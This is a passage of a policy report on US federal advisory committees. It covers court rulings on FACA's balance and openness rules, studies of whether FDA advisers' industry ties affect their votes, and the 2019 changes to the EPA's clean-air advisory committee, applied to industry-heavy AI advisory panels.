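Public health groups had less success with the committees that advise US trade negotiators. They asked for a public health representative on each of six industry committees, including the one for information technology and electronic commerce, and the government never replied. Writing for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, Smith (2008) found in *Cpath v. Office of US Trade* that the court had no meaningful standard to apply. Congress had asked for trade committees that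 represented industry, labour, agricultural or service interests "insofar as is practicable". The judges saw no reasoned way to decide whether adding a health expert would improve the balance or be practicable. Smith stressed that the holding was narrow and left open whether courts could review other kinds of committee.

The Environmental Protection Agency's ban on advisers who held its research grants led to further rulings in 2020. The First Circuit, which covers parts of New England, held that judges can enforce at least the outer limits of the balance clause because they are used to working with concepts such as fairness, balance and influence. It also recognised that an agency can strike many different balances. In a parallel case, a trial judge in Washington had agreed with Silberman that courts could not review the balance clause. The appeals court there reversed the judge's decision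 for other reasons and did not rule on whether courts can review the clause.

The table gives the position of the six appeals courts that Bates and Smith discuss.

| Federal appeals court | Can courts review balance? | Can courts review inappropriate influence? |
|---|---|---|
| District of Columbia (1989) | Yes, according to two of three judges | Yes, according to two of three judges |
| First Circuit (2020) | Yes | Yes |
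| Fifth Circuit (1999) | Yes | Yes |
| Ninth Circuit (2008) | No for industry trade committees, otherwise undecided | Undecided |
| Tenth Circuit (2004) | Yes | No |
| Eleventh Circuit (1994) | Not decided directly, but it upheld an order against an unbalanced committee | Undecided |

Most of these courts will hear a complaint about balance. But the complaints in the 1983, 1989 and 1999 cases all failed, because the judges compared each committee's membership with its function and gave the government considerable discretion.

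### Who can sue

A plaintiff in federal court must show a concrete injury. This is easy when a committee meets in secret, because anyone denied the information that FACA guarantees has suffered one. In the policing case, the government conceded that its failure to announce meetings and release records caused such an injury.

An injury from a committee's lack of balance is harder to show, and Bates called this part of his decision the closest call. The plaintiff, the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, is a civil rights organisation that has worked on police reform since 1940. It had written to the Attorney General asking for commissioners from outside law enforcement, and the commission's leaders ignored the request. Bates held that the fund's injury was the lack of a representative voice on the commission. People with a direct interest in a committee's work have a right to fair consideration, though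 not to a seat.

Plaintiffs do worse when they complain about what a committee may recommend. In 2016, tobacco companies challenged three of the twelve members of a committee on menthol cigarettes over alleged conflicts of interest. The appeals court in Washington dismissed the case because the committee's report might never lead to action against the companies. The companies were not suing under FACA and did not claim that the committee left out their views. A group that objected to the shareholdings of an AI panel's members might have its case dismissed for the same reason. It would probably do better to nominate a candidate and sue if the candidate was refused.

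### What plaintiffs have won

The policing commission is the clearest example of a one-sided panel. Its job was to improve American policing, including relations between the police and the public, but all eighteen members were current or former law enforcement officials. None was a defence lawyer, an academic or a representative of a civil rights or community group. The government did not argue that the membership was balanced, and Bates wrote that he could hardly think of a starker violation.

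Bates ruled on October 1, 2020, five months after the fund sued and less than four weeks before the commission's report was due. He ordered the government to balance the membership, halted the commission's proceedings and barred the release of any report until it complied with FACA. He refused, for the time being, to issue a use injunction, which would have permanently prohibited the government from using the commission's work. The appeals court in Washington regards such injunctions as a last resort, partly because of concerns about free speech. In a second opinion that November, which Interfaith Alliance quotes, Bates chose a conspicuous disclaimer as a remedy, so that every reader would learn that the report was unlawful. Such a disclaimer may make readers trust a report less, but it does not change the recommendations.

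Some judges have gone further. In 2019, a federal court in Montana prohibited further use of a royalty committee's recommendations. In 2009, a court in Idaho barred the Forest Service from relying on two committees' findings in future decisions. In 1999, a court in Washington state told trade officials to make a good-faith effort to appoint at least one qualified environmental representative to a committee, but let the committee continue its work.

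The first ruling on an AI panel concerned openness and did not change the panel's membership. EPIC, the privacy group that sued the drone committee, also sued the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised Congress and the President. In June 2020, a federal judge in Washington ordered the commission to start giving timely notice of its meetings.

A recent case about climate science also concerned openness. The Energy Department had assembled a small Climate Working Group as part of the administration's effort to undo the finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health, which underpins federal climate rules. Two environmental groups complained that the panel worked in secret and was not fairly balanced. On January 30, 2026, Judge William Young in Massachusetts declared that FACA applied to the panel and that the department had acted unlawfully, according to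 Bloomberg Law's *Climate Working Group Violated Federal Law, Court Declares* (2026). The main dispute was therefore whether the government had to follow the Act.

Many plaintiffs have won nothing so far. On January 20, 2025, the day President Trump created the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), three sets of plaintiffs sued, arguing that it was an advisory committee. The government replied that DOGE had no fixed membership and gave no advice as a group. It later argued that Elon Musk, who led DOGE, was a presidential adviser and therefore covered by the exemption for federal employees.

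Two sets of plaintiffs dropped their cases within four months. In the third case, both sides had finished their written arguments on the government's motion to dismiss by June 2025. Judge Jia Cobb had still not ruled on the motion when the docket was last updated in July 2026, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Public Citizen, Inc. v. Trump*. By then, the July 4, 2026 deadline for DOGE's recommendations had passed.

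Interfaith Alliance and several other religious groups sued over the Religious Liberty Commission in February 2026. The commission's members are all Christians except one Orthodox rabbi, although the President asked it to celebrate religious pluralism. The groups suing include Muslim, Sikh and Hindu organisations, and one plaintiff, a minister, says he sought a seat and did not get one. They want the court to declare the commission unlawful, order the release of its papers and require a disclaimer on its report. They did not ask the court to halt the commission's work, which is due to finish in September 2027. Their lawyers may have thought a judge would be unwilling to order that.

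### The vaccine committee

The ruling with the largest effect on advice concerns the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices, which recommends vaccines to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Its advice has unusual force because federal law requires insurers to cover the vaccines it recommends at no cost to patients. In June 2025, Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. dismissed all seventeen members and began appointing replacements, who voted to weaken several recommendations. The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued.

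On March 16, 2026, Murphy, a federal judge in Massachusetts, found that the plaintiffs would probably succeed in showing that the new committee was not fairly balanced. It had fifteen members by then, and he assumed that the two newest were qualified. Of the other thirteen, he found six appeared to have no expertise in vaccines and three had too little. These nine included a psychiatrist, a transplant surgeon and a professor of operations management who had published two papers on vaccines, both in the months around his appointment. Murphy accepted that many were experts in their own fields. But the committee's charter required expertise in vaccines or immunisation, and he reasoned that people without it could not represent the range of views among experts.

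Kennedy's selection process also counted against him. Selecting new members had traditionally taken about two years and involved a wide call for candidates, letters of recommendation, ethics forms and a detailed review. This time it took less than four months, even on the most generous reading, and the first replacements were announced two days after the dismissals. The department published no notice in the Federal Register and ignored its own online application system. It gave no reason for departing from the charter or the committee's balance plan, which still existed although GSA no longer required one.

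As a remedy, the plaintiffs wanted Murphy to ban the committee from meeting, while the government proposed that he suspend only enough appointees to restore the balance. He rejected both, the second because it would have meant choosing the committee himself. Instead he suspended all thirteen appointments and every vote the new committee had taken, and left Kennedy free to appoint a lawful committee. He also suspended a January 2026 memo that had cut the list of routine childhood vaccines from seventeen to eleven, mainly because the CDC had issued it without consulting the committee.

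These are preliminary orders, and the government has appealed. In June, it asked the First Circuit to expedite the appeal, arguing that no newly licensed vaccine for flu, COVID or RSV could join the official schedule for the coming winter while the committee could not act (*Defendants' Motion to Expedite Appeal*, 2026). The court heard the case on October 6. The government's lawyer said the committee still could not meet because of concerns that a judge might block any new appointments too (Raymond, 2026, *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy's vaccine panel appointments*). One of the appeals judges said he couldn't tell what authority Murphy's order rested on (Law360, *1st Circ. Sees Gaps In Order Halting RFK's Vaccine Advisers*). The First Circuit does not appear to have ruled by early December 2026.

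The order changed the advice in force by suspending the new committee's recommendations. But it did not produce a balanced committee that looked at the same evidence and reached its own conclusions, and the country had no working committee for at least six months.

Murphy's reasoning may also be of limited use against industry-heavy panels. He faulted the vaccine committee for its lack of expertise and for the way Kennedy chose its members. AI company staff usually have the expertise that most of the committee's new members lacked. Murphy did not rule on the plaintiffs' separate claim of inappropriate influence.

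### How an AI panel would fare

Courts have enforced FACA's rules on openness more readily than its rule on balance. Plaintiffs can more easily show an injury from secrecy, and the violation is usually clear once a judge decides that the Act applies. The successful challenges over balance involved extreme facts. In the policing case, every member came from one side, and in the vaccine case, nine of the thirteen challenged members seemed to lack the expertise that the committee's charter required.

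No court appears to have ruled on the balance of a federal AI panel. If a civil society group nominated a candidate for PCAST, was turned down, and sued over the committee's study of AI risks, it could probably show an injury, at least in Washington, D.C., or Massachusetts, because the study directly affects its work. It would have a harder time in California, where the Ninth Circuit has not decided whether courts can review the balance of committees other than trade committees.

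The group would also need a legal basis for suing. FACA gives private citizens no right to sue, so plaintiffs usually rely on the Administrative Procedure Act, which covers federal agencies. But an advisory committee is not an agency, and PCAST reports to the President, so the group might need a writ of mandamus, an order that compels officials to perform a duty. Bates granted one against the policing commission, but the plaintiff must show a "clear and indisputable" right to it, which is difficult when the duty is as vague as fair balance.

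On the merits, the government would probably say that the study is technical and that technology executives are experts, an argument Friedman might have accepted. It could also cite the 1983 case if the President had said he wanted advice from business leaders. The plaintiffs' best reply would be that PCAST's questions go well beyond engineering, because the control and accountability of AI models affect the whole public, much as policing does. They could also follow Murphy and look for gaps in expertise. The study covers biosecurity, for example, so a panel with nobody who understood it would be open to challenge.

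Such cases are harder to win now that balance plans are no longer compulsory. Bates relied on the detailed rules in force in 2020, which required an agency to describe how it would consider a cross-section of the people affected. Murphy relied on the vaccine committee's own plan. An agency can now set up an AI panel without a plan, so a judge would have little more to rely on than the statute and the panel's charter.

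A challenge to the balance of PCAST or a similar panel would therefore probably fail, unless the panel excluded every opposing view or plainly lacked expertise in its own subject. A suit over secret meetings or withheld papers would have a much better chance.

Even winning a lawsuit over balance might not change much. The 1999 trade order called for only one environmental representative, and Edwards wrote in 1989 that plaintiffs need not get every viewpoint they want or as many seats as they ask for. PCAST has room for about ten more members, so the White House could appoint two or three critics of the AI industry and argue that it had fixed the imbalance. These critics would be heavily outvoted, but they might still affect the report by asking awkward questions or writing a dissent, particularly if they could see the companies' evidence.

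Neither Bates nor Murphy mentions a committee that gained members under a court order and then changed its recommendations, so evidence on how membership affects advice has to come from other sources, starting with committees whose members vote in public.

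## Votes by drug advisers with ties to industry

The committees that advise the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on medicines provide the best statistical evidence on whether financial ties affect advice. The FDA asks a committee a specific question, such as whether it should approve a new drug, and each member's vote is public. Members disclose their financial interests in the company that makes the drug, known as the sponsor, and in its competitors. Researchers can therefore compare the votes of members with and without ties who heard the same presentations and answered the same question. The committees have held hundreds of meetings since the late 1990s, enough for researchers to detect fairly small differences.

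The voting members are mostly outside doctors and scientists who serve as special government employees. A committee can also include an industry representative, who has no vote and is exempt from the conflict-of-interest rules, according to the Government Accountability Office's *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026). The voting studies therefore examine independent experts with some financial link to a company, such as a consulting contract or shares, rather than company staff. In April 2025, the FDA's commissioner announced that the agency would remove industry representatives wherever the law allowed.

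The FDA usually does what its committees recommend. Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, examined 409 meetings held from 2010 to 2021. By November 2022, the agency's decisions matched 262 of the 298 votes they could compare, or 88%. The FDA had approved 97% of the new drugs committees supported and 33% of those they opposed. Some of the opposed drugs were approved years later, possibly because of new evidence. One year after a negative vote, the FDA was still withholding approval in 88% of cases.

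These figures do not prove that the votes change decisions. Daval and colleagues point out that members may simply be predicting the FDA's decision, or that the agency may organise a committee to favour the decision it wants. The FDA also consults committees less often, with 50 meetings in 2012 and 18 in 2021. In 2025 it went against three of seven votes (McKenzie, 2026, *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025*).

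### Do members with ties vote differently?

Public concern about these committees grew after Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx from the market in 2004. Four of the six members of the committee that recommended the drug in 1999 had needed conflict-of-interest waivers.

*Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure* (Lurie et al., 2006) examined 221 meetings of 16 drug committees from 2001 to 2004. About 28% of members and voting consultants disclosed a conflict, but only 1% of members withdrew from a meeting because of one. Many of the ties were modest, though about a fifth of the consulting arrangements were worth more than $10,000 and 30% of the investments more than $25,000.

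When Lurie and colleagues compared whole meetings, they found no significant relationship between the rate of conflicts and the votes. When they compared individual voters, they found a weak tendency for members with conflicts to support the drug. The most consistent link was between having ties to the drug's competitors and voting for the drug. Self-interest does not easily explain that result, because those members would seem to have a financial reason to oppose the drug. Perhaps specialists who work with drug companies tend to think well of new drugs, whoever makes them.

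Removing every adviser with a conflict of interest would have made the vote less favourable to the drug at most meetings, but it would not have changed which side had the majority at any meeting.

*Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) used a much larger data set of 15,739 votes by 1,379 members at 379 meetings from 1997 to 2011. The odds of voting for the sponsor were 1.49 times as high for members with ties only to the sponsor as for members with no ties. For members with ties to both the sponsor and its competitors, the odds were 1.16 times as high, a difference that was not statistically significant and could easily be due to chance. For members who sat on advisory boards for the sponsor and no other company, the odds were 4.97 times as high.

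Odds are the chance of a yes divided by the chance of a no. Suppose members without ties support the sponsor 60% of the time. Their odds are then 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. Multiplying by 1.49 gives odds of about 2.24, or a 69% chance of supporting the sponsor. The same calculation gives about 64% for members with ties to both sides and 88% for members of the sponsor's advisory boards.

These results fit the idea that a member's interest in a competitor offsets an interest in the sponsor. Relias Media, a medical publisher, reported that the author was surprised by this, since people tend to assume that more ties mean more bias. But the evidence for the difference is weak. The published p-values imply 95% confidence intervals, the ranges reasonably compatible with the data, of roughly 1.04 to 2.14 for ties to the sponsor alone and 0.77 to 1.75 for ties to both. These overlap so much that the true ratios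 could be the same. The interval for advisory boards is about 1.6 to 15, so that effect is probably real, but its size could be anywhere from moderate to very large.

Searle Civil Justice Institute's *FDA Advisory Committees* (2013) examined 5,719 votes on drug approvals from 1997 to 2012. Experts with conflicts of interest voted for approval 64.2% of the time and experts without them 62.6%, a difference that was not significant. Members with ties to the sponsor voted for approval about as often as members with ties to competitors. The institute's board of overseers included lawyers from Pfizer and GlaxoSmithKline, while Lurie worked for Public Citizen, the consumer group that lost the 1989 case about food safety advisers. Readers might reasonably want other researchers to reproduce both sets of results.

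Two of the researchers behind the 2013 report later published a peer-reviewed analysis, *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts* (Cooper and Golec, 2019). It found a consistent but weak positive relationship between conflicts and votes for approval under the FDA's own narrow measure of a conflict. Under a broader measure, the relationship was significantly negative, so members with ties were less likely to vote for approval. Members' expertise and other characteristics predicted their votes better than their finances did.

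Studies of a single committee are usually too small to establish whether industry ties affect votes. *Characteristics and conflicts of interest at Food and Drug Administration Gastrointestinal Drug* (Khan, Elsolh and colleagues, 2021) examined 476 votes at 34 meetings of the FDA's gastrointestinal committee from 1998 to 2018 and found no significant link between ties and votes. Only 33 of the votes came from members with ties to the sponsor. The odds ratio for those members was 1.18, with an interval from 0.56 to 2.39, so the result is compatible with no bias but also with as much bias as Pham-Kanter found in the larger study, where the odds ratio was 1.49.

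### From individual votes to a committee's recommendation

A bias in individual votes may have little effect on the result if few members have it. Pham-Kanter's data contain between thirteen and fourteen votes per question, and on average 13% of members at a meeting had a conflict, or about two people. The table applies her odds ratios to an imaginary committee of thirteen. On this committee, members without ties support the sponsor 60% of the time, everyone votes independently, and seven votes are enough for a recommendation.

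| Type of tie | Chance that a member with the tie supports the sponsor | Chance that the committee does, if two members have the tie | Chance that the committee does, if seven members have the tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 77% | 77% |
| Sponsor only | 69% | 80% | 87% |
| Sponsor's advisory board | 88% | 86% | 98% |

Two members with ordinary ties to the sponsor raise the chance of a favourable recommendation by only three percentage points. Recounts of real votes are consistent with this. The Searle Civil Justice Institute removed all members with conflicts from its sample of votes on 416 drugs, and only five results changed. Two tied votes became rejections, one tied vote became an approval, one rejection became a tied vote and another became an approval. Removing only the members with ties to the sponsor did not change any results.

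The increase is ten points with seven such members and 21 points with seven members of the sponsor's advisory boards. So a bias that hardly matters on today's drug committees could matter a lot on a panel where most members have industry ties. This extrapolation assumes that members with ties behave the same way when they are in the majority.

Recounting votes also misses persuasion. If a well-known consultant convinces five colleagues that a side effect is harmless, all six vote for the drug. Comparing their votes then shows no gap between the consultant and the others, and a recount without the consultant's vote still includes the five votes the consultant changed. Comparing whole meetings can detect this influence, but meetings also differ in the drugs they consider. Neither Lurie and colleagues nor the Searle Civil Justice Institute found a significant relationship when comparing meetings.

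### What happened when the FDA excluded conflicted experts

In 2007, Congress limited the number of waivers that the FDA could grant to committee members with conflicts. The FDA was to grant them only when the member's expertise was essential to the committee. Members also generally had to stay away from a meeting if they, their spouse or their minor children had more than $50,000 in interests that it could affect. On the gastrointestinal committee, the share of votes from members with conflicts fell from about a third in 2001–2005 to 8% in 2006–2010.

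The law removed people for their finances rather than their opinions, so evidence from the change avoids much of the selection problem. Cooper and Golec found that after the law, the average expertise of committee members dropped sharply and votes for approval increased. If financial ties had been the main reason for votes in favour of drugs, approval votes should have fallen.

However, other things may have changed at the same time. The FDA chooses which drugs to send to a committee, and companies may have submitted stronger applications after the Vioxx affair. It is also unclear whether the extra votes for approval were mistakes. Less expert members might overlook dangers, or they might be right to worry less than specialists do about minor ones.

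Congress removed the limit on waivers in 2012, which critics described as a top priority of the drug industry. One critic, a former FDA official named Wood, warned that panels with too many members who had industry ties might dismiss evidence of risks, according to Medical Xpress (2013). Waivers have remained rare anyway, with between zero and almost 4% of meeting participants receiving one each year from fiscal year 2015 to 2024, according to GAO.

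Excluding advisers with industry ties would plausibly reduce a committee's expertise, because drug companies want to hire the best specialists. Eastern Research Group, a consultancy that studied the question for the FDA, found that standing members with more expertise were more likely to have received conflict-of-interest waivers. Kyle and Camara, in *Experts and Financial Ties*, report that advisers with industry ties publish more and win more grants from the National Institutes of Health. These measures of expertise are imperfect, since industry funding can itself help a researcher publish.

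Kyle and Camara also used a statistical model of voting to separate each member's skill from the bias associated with financial ties. Ties were associated with both greater skill and a greater probability of voting for a drug. Removing the ties would change the probability of a favourable vote only slightly. These estimates depend on the model's assumptions about how skilled and biased people vote, because nobody can observe skill directly.

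Only a few researchers have tried to measure whether committees with conflicted members give worse advice. Golec and Cooper (2015), in *FDA Advisory Committees*, compared committee votes with the FDA's later decisions and with investors' expectations. Investors have almost the same information as committee members, according to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, so the sponsor's share price should reflect how good the drug looks. Committees with conflicted members agreed with both benchmarks more often when they recommended a drug, according to Policy and Medicine's *Report Finds “Conflicts of Interest” Have No Effect on FDA Advisory Committee* (2015).

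That is some evidence against the view that ties make advice worse, but neither benchmark measures what happened to patients. The FDA bases its decision partly on the committee's vote, so agreement between them is not an independent check. Investors try to predict whether a company will make money, and a drug can be profitable without being especially safe. A better test would follow the recommended drugs for years and count safety warnings and withdrawals.

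### Patients, consumers and members of the public

Drug committees also include people who are supposed to speak for the public. By law, each has a consumer representative, and since 1991 the FDA has appointed patient representatives. These members rarely have direct ties to drug companies, but many belong to organisations that do.

Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, examined 234 voting meetings from 2013 to 2022. They looked up each representative's role in advocacy groups and checked whether drug companies had funded those groups in the same year. At 38% of the meetings, at least one patient or consumer representative was active in a group with such funding. At 11%, the funding came from the sponsor of the drug under review. About half of the patient representatives with affiliations, and nearly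 three quarters of the consumer representatives, held senior posts in their groups, such as director, founder or board member.

The public often had no way of knowing that a representative was affiliated with a group funded by drug companies. Many of these affiliations did not come up at the meetings, and even when a representative named the group, no rule required anyone to name its donors. The FDA's disclosure form covers such relationships in a section that takes up about 2% of the form and does not explicitly mention organisations. Kanter and Mankowitz probably undercounted the links, because they treated a group as having no drug company donors when they could not find any. They did not test whether the funding affected votes.

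The 2013 report contains weak evidence that conflicts of interest may affect the votes of patient and consumer representatives more than those of experts. Patient representatives with conflicts voted for approval 86% of the time, compared with 68% for those without. Consumer representatives with conflicts did so 69% of the time, compared with 56% for those without. Neither difference was quite statistically significant, and these members had only a small fraction of the conflicts in the sample. But both gaps are much larger than the gap among experts, which was less than two percentage points. One possible reason is that experts rely more on their own reading of the trial data. Patients may also want new treatments so badly that they both join company-funded groups and vote for drugs.

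The association between financial ties and support for a drug is strongest among members of the public who speak at the meetings. *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees* (2026), a systematic review of 18 studies, describes the evidence on members' votes as mixed, but speakers with financial conflicts were consistently more likely to give favourable testimony, with odds ratios from 3.0 to 6.1. Companies sometimes pay for these speakers' travel or ask them to attend, and they have an obvious reason to choose people who like the drug. The payments may therefore have affected which opinions the committee heard, even if they didn't change any speaker's mind.

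### The pooled evidence

In 2011, researchers had little evidence beyond case studies on whether conflicts of interest affected medical recommendations. Norris, Holmer and colleagues (2011), in *Conflict of Interest in Clinical Practice Guideline Development*, found no statistical evidence on this question, but they found a survey in which 7% of guideline authors thought their own industry relationships influenced their conclusions, while 19% thought such relationships influenced their colleagues' recommendations.

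Nine years later, *Association between conflicts of interest and favourable recommendations in clinical guidelines* (Nejstgaard, Bero and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 21 studies of drugs and medical devices, obtained unpublished data for 11 of them, and combined the results. It reports relative risks, which are simpler than odds ratios. A relative risk of 1.20 means that favourable recommendations were 20% more common when conflicts were present.

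| What the researchers compared | Relative risk | 95% confidence interval | Size of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical guidelines | 1.26 | 0.93 to 1.69 | 86 guidelines |
| Advisory committee reports | 1.20 | 0.99 to 1.45 | 629 reports |
| Votes of individual committee members | 1.14 | 1.07 to 1.21 | 17,816 votes |
| Opinion pieces | 2.62 | 0.91 to 7.55 | 284 pieces |
| Narrative reviews | 1.20 | 0.97 to 1.49 | 457 reviews |

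The result for individual votes is the most precise. Applied to a 60% baseline, it gives a 68% chance of a favourable vote, which is close to Pham-Kanter's figure for ties to the sponsor alone. The two figures are not independent, because the studies cover many of the same FDA meetings.

The intervals for guidelines and committee reports both include 1, which would mean no association. Nejstgaard and colleagues still conclude that there is an association, because all the estimates point in the same direction and the four types of document together give 1.26, with an interval from 1.09 to 1.44. They had not planned that combined analysis. Lima, Mirza and Guyatt (2023), in *How to recognize a trustworthy clinical practice guideline*, regard the influence of conflicts on guidelines as uncertain, since the interval also allows for conflicts making favourable recommendations less likely. Both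 readings of the guideline figure are defensible, but the evidence on individual votes is harder to dismiss.

In a smaller analysis within their review, Nejstgaard and colleagues compared documents by whether at least half of the authors or committee members had financial conflicts, and found no difference in the effect. They describe the analysis as simplistic and based on little data, so it cannot rule out a substantial difference. None of the studies had data on whether conflicts matter more when the chair or lead author has them.

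The review also contains a little evidence on professional outlook. In a study of 12 guidelines on breast cancer screening, panels with a radiologist were about twice as likely to recommend routine screening, although the confidence interval (0.92 to 4.77) includes the possibility of no difference. Radiologists may believe in screening because they see the cancers it finds, but they also earn money from it, so the study does not separate the effect of outlook from that of financial interest.

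### Confounding and undisclosed ties

Nejstgaard and colleagues judged that 15 of the 21 studies dealt inadequately with confounding, which occurs when another factor is related to both the ties and the votes. Suppose that a cancer committee and an allergy committee each cast 100 votes. Members vote yes 80% of the time on the cancer committee, which sees better drugs, and 50% of the time on the allergy committee. People with ties cast 30 of the cancer committee's votes and 10 of the allergy committee's. Nobody is biased, so members with ties vote yes at the same rate as the other members of their committee.

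Pooling the votes still produces a gap. Members with ties cast 24 yes votes on the cancer committee and 5 on the other, for a total of 29 out of 40 votes (73%). The remaining members cast 56 and 45, for a total of 101 out of 160 (63%). The difference is as large as the effect Pham-Kanter found for ties to the sponsor. Comparing members who voted on the same question avoids this problem.

Even that comparison cannot show that money changed anyone's vote. A company presumably picks advisory board members from doctors who already think well of its work, and they might have voted for its drug anyway. This could explain part of the large odds ratio for advisory boards. A stronger study would follow the same people before and after they acquired a tie.

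Undisclosed ties probably push the estimates the other way, because some members who have ties are counted in the "no ties" group. If ties do increase favourable votes, this makes the two groups look more alike than they should. Eleven of the 21 studies in the review relied only on what the documents disclosed. *Underreporting of conflicts of interest in clinical practice guidelines*, a study of 45 Danish guidelines, found that 53% of guideline authors had conflicts, but only one guideline contained any conflict of interest statement. FDA members must file disclosure forms, so the error in the voting studies is probably smaller.

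### From consultants to chief executives

The members in these studies had much weaker ties than many members of AI panels. Across 17 meetings of the FDA's opioid committees from 2018 to 2025, the agency sent 496 invitations and granted one waiver for a financial conflict of interest, according to GAO. The waiver went to someone whose stock in two competing companies was worth between $25,000 and $50,000, less than 5% of their investments outside real estate. An AI company's chief executive owes the company a legal duty, may have most of their wealth in it, and could lose their job for recommending something that seriously harmed it.

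These studies cannot confirm that bias grows in proportion to the stake, because they include hardly any votes from members with large interests. The FDA excludes such people unless it especially needs them. The high figure for advisory boards suggests that a close relationship with one company affects votes more than an ordinary contract does. A doctor on a company's advisory board still depends much less on the company than its chief executive does.

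The offsetting effect of ties to competitors may also be weaker for AI. When a committee votes on one company's drug, a rejection can help that company's rivals. A rule that requires all AI developers to test their models could impose costs on all of them, so each additional developer a professor consults for may give the professor another reason to oppose it. Ties to competitors might still offset each other on questions that divide the companies, such as whether developers should publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves.

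Drug committees also answer narrow questions using clinical trials, most of which follow established methods. An AI panel may have to decide which dangers to study and what would count as evidence of them. Nejstgaard and colleagues suggest that conflicts of interest may matter more where authors have more room for interpretation. This could explain why the estimate for opinion pieces was the highest, though it was also the least precise. If they are right, financial ties could affect an AI panel's advice more than they affect votes on drugs, and much of the effect would be in the panel's choice of topics and wording, which a study of votes would miss.

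## What happened when a committee's members were replaced

Studies of votes compare members of the same committee, so they can miss influences on the whole group, such as a persuasive chair or a narrow agenda. These influences may become visible when an official replaces the members and the advice changes. If the question and the evidence have stayed nearly the same, the new members are the most likely explanation.

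A change in advice after a committee's members are replaced is good evidence that the choice of members matters. It is weaker evidence that members' industry jobs matter, because the official who chose the new members may still have picked them for their views.

New evidence could also explain a change in advice. That explanation is easier to rule out if the dismissed members and their replacements answer the same question at the same time, since both groups can then read the same studies. Two such groups did this in 2019, in a dispute over air pollution.

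### New advisers on fine particles

Fine particulate matter, or soot, consists of specks no more than 2.5 micrometres across, about a thirtieth of the width of a human hair. Its sources include coal-fired power plants and vehicle exhausts, and researchers have linked it to heart disease, lung disease and early death. US law requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to review its limits on soot every five years with advice from the Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee (CASAC). The committee has seven members, who must include a physician, a member of the National Academy of Sciences and someone from a state air pollution agency. For about four decades it had also consulted panels of outside specialists, although only the seven members could approve the final advice.

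This review mainly considered whether to keep the annual limit of 12 micrograms per cubic metre of air, set in 2012. On October 31, 2017, Scott Pruitt, then head of the EPA, barred scientists who held the agency's research grants from its advisory committees. He did not bar scientists who received money from industry.

Pruitt also chose a new chair for CASAC, Tony Cox, a consultant whom the US Chamber of Commerce had nominated. *Meet 7 science advisers under Trump* (Chemnick, 2019) reports that Cox had consulted for the American Petroleum Institute since the 1980s and that his past clients included Exxon Mobil. The agency's career staff had noted possible conflicts of interest and had recommended Elizabeth Anne Sheppard, a biostatistician at the University of Washington, as chair.

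In October 2018, Pruitt's successor, Andrew Wheeler, appointed five new members and dismissed the specialist panel on particles. The panel had about two dozen members, most of them university researchers (Reilly, 2018, *EPA scraps science panel*). A spokesman said Wheeler wanted to concentrate authority in the seven-member committee. The EPA was also rushing the review because Pruitt had moved its deadline up by about two years, to late 2020.

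The table shows where CASAC's members worked in July 2019 and after two later rounds of appointments. The 2022 figures come from the committee's letter, CASAC (2022), and the 2026 figures from EPA's *Administrator Zeldin Announces Selection of Members to the Clean Air Scientific Advisory* (2026).

| Main employer | July 2019 | March 2022 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| University or research institute | 1 | 6 | 0 |
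| State or local agency | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Federal agency (retired) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Consultancy | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Manufacturer | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Private medical practice | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The 2019 committee was not industry-heavy. Chemnick describes only one member, Cox, as having industry clients, although he was also the chair. A former head of the EPA office that supports the agency's science advisers told her that Cox dominated the discussion at one meeting and seemed determined to win over the other members.

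The largest group came from state and local agencies, which have a stake in the pollution limits because they must make polluted areas meet them. One of these agencies, the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality, had challenged the EPA's tighter limit on ozone. In *CASAC Review of EPA’s Integrated Science Assessment (ISA) for Particulate Matter*, former members of the CASAC Particulate Matter Review Panel (2018) complained that the EPA had filled the committee mostly with stakeholders, chosen for where they lived and their links to state government rather than for their research.

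### What the two groups advised in 2019

Wheeler's appointees sometimes disagreed with him. By December 2018, two of them, the lung specialist Mark Frampton and the ecologist Tim Lewis, had called for the specialist panel's return (Reilly, 2018). In April 2019, the whole committee told Wheeler that the evidence exceeded the expertise of its members, "or indeed of any seven individuals". It asked him to reappoint the old panel or a similar one.

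Wheeler instead named a pool of outside consultants that September and added Ronald Kendall to the committee (EPA, *Administrator Wheeler Announces New CASAC Member, Pool of NAAQS Subject Matter Experts*, 2019). The American Thoracic Society, a professional body for lung specialists, later complained that the consultants had "significant industry connections" (*EPA Issues Final Particulate Matter Standard*, 2020).

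Twenty of the dismissed scientists met anyway in October 2019, hosted by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group. They agreed that the limits were too lenient, according to the group's *Air Pollution Experts Say Current Standards Must Be Strengthened to Protect Public* (2019). They recommended an annual limit of 8 to 10 micrograms, and repeated this the next year in an article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. In that article, they estimated that long-term exposure would cause 13,500 to 52,100 deaths a year even if the air just met the existing limits, according to the legal news site JD Supra.

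CASAC gave its own advice on December 16, 2019. It recommended keeping the daily limit of 35 micrograms but could not agree on the annual limit of 12, which some members wanted to keep and others wanted to lower. EPA's *Review of the National Ambient Air Quality Standards for Particulate Matter* (2020) summarizes their reasons.

Both sides accepted that people who breathe more fine particles tend to die earlier. They disagreed about whether the particles were the cause at levels below 12 micrograms per cubic meter. The members who wanted to keep the limit thought errors in measuring exposure and other differences between places could explain the pattern. They also argued that reviews of accountability studies, which check whether deaths fall after pollution does, had not clearly shown a benefit. They gave little weight to the EPA's estimates of deaths because its staff had treated statistical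 associations as causes.

The other members replied that researchers had found the association in many places and populations, using different methods. Experiments on animals and human volunteers also showed how particles could damage the body. These members considered it "highly unlikely" that confounding or some other non-causal explanation could account for all the evidence.

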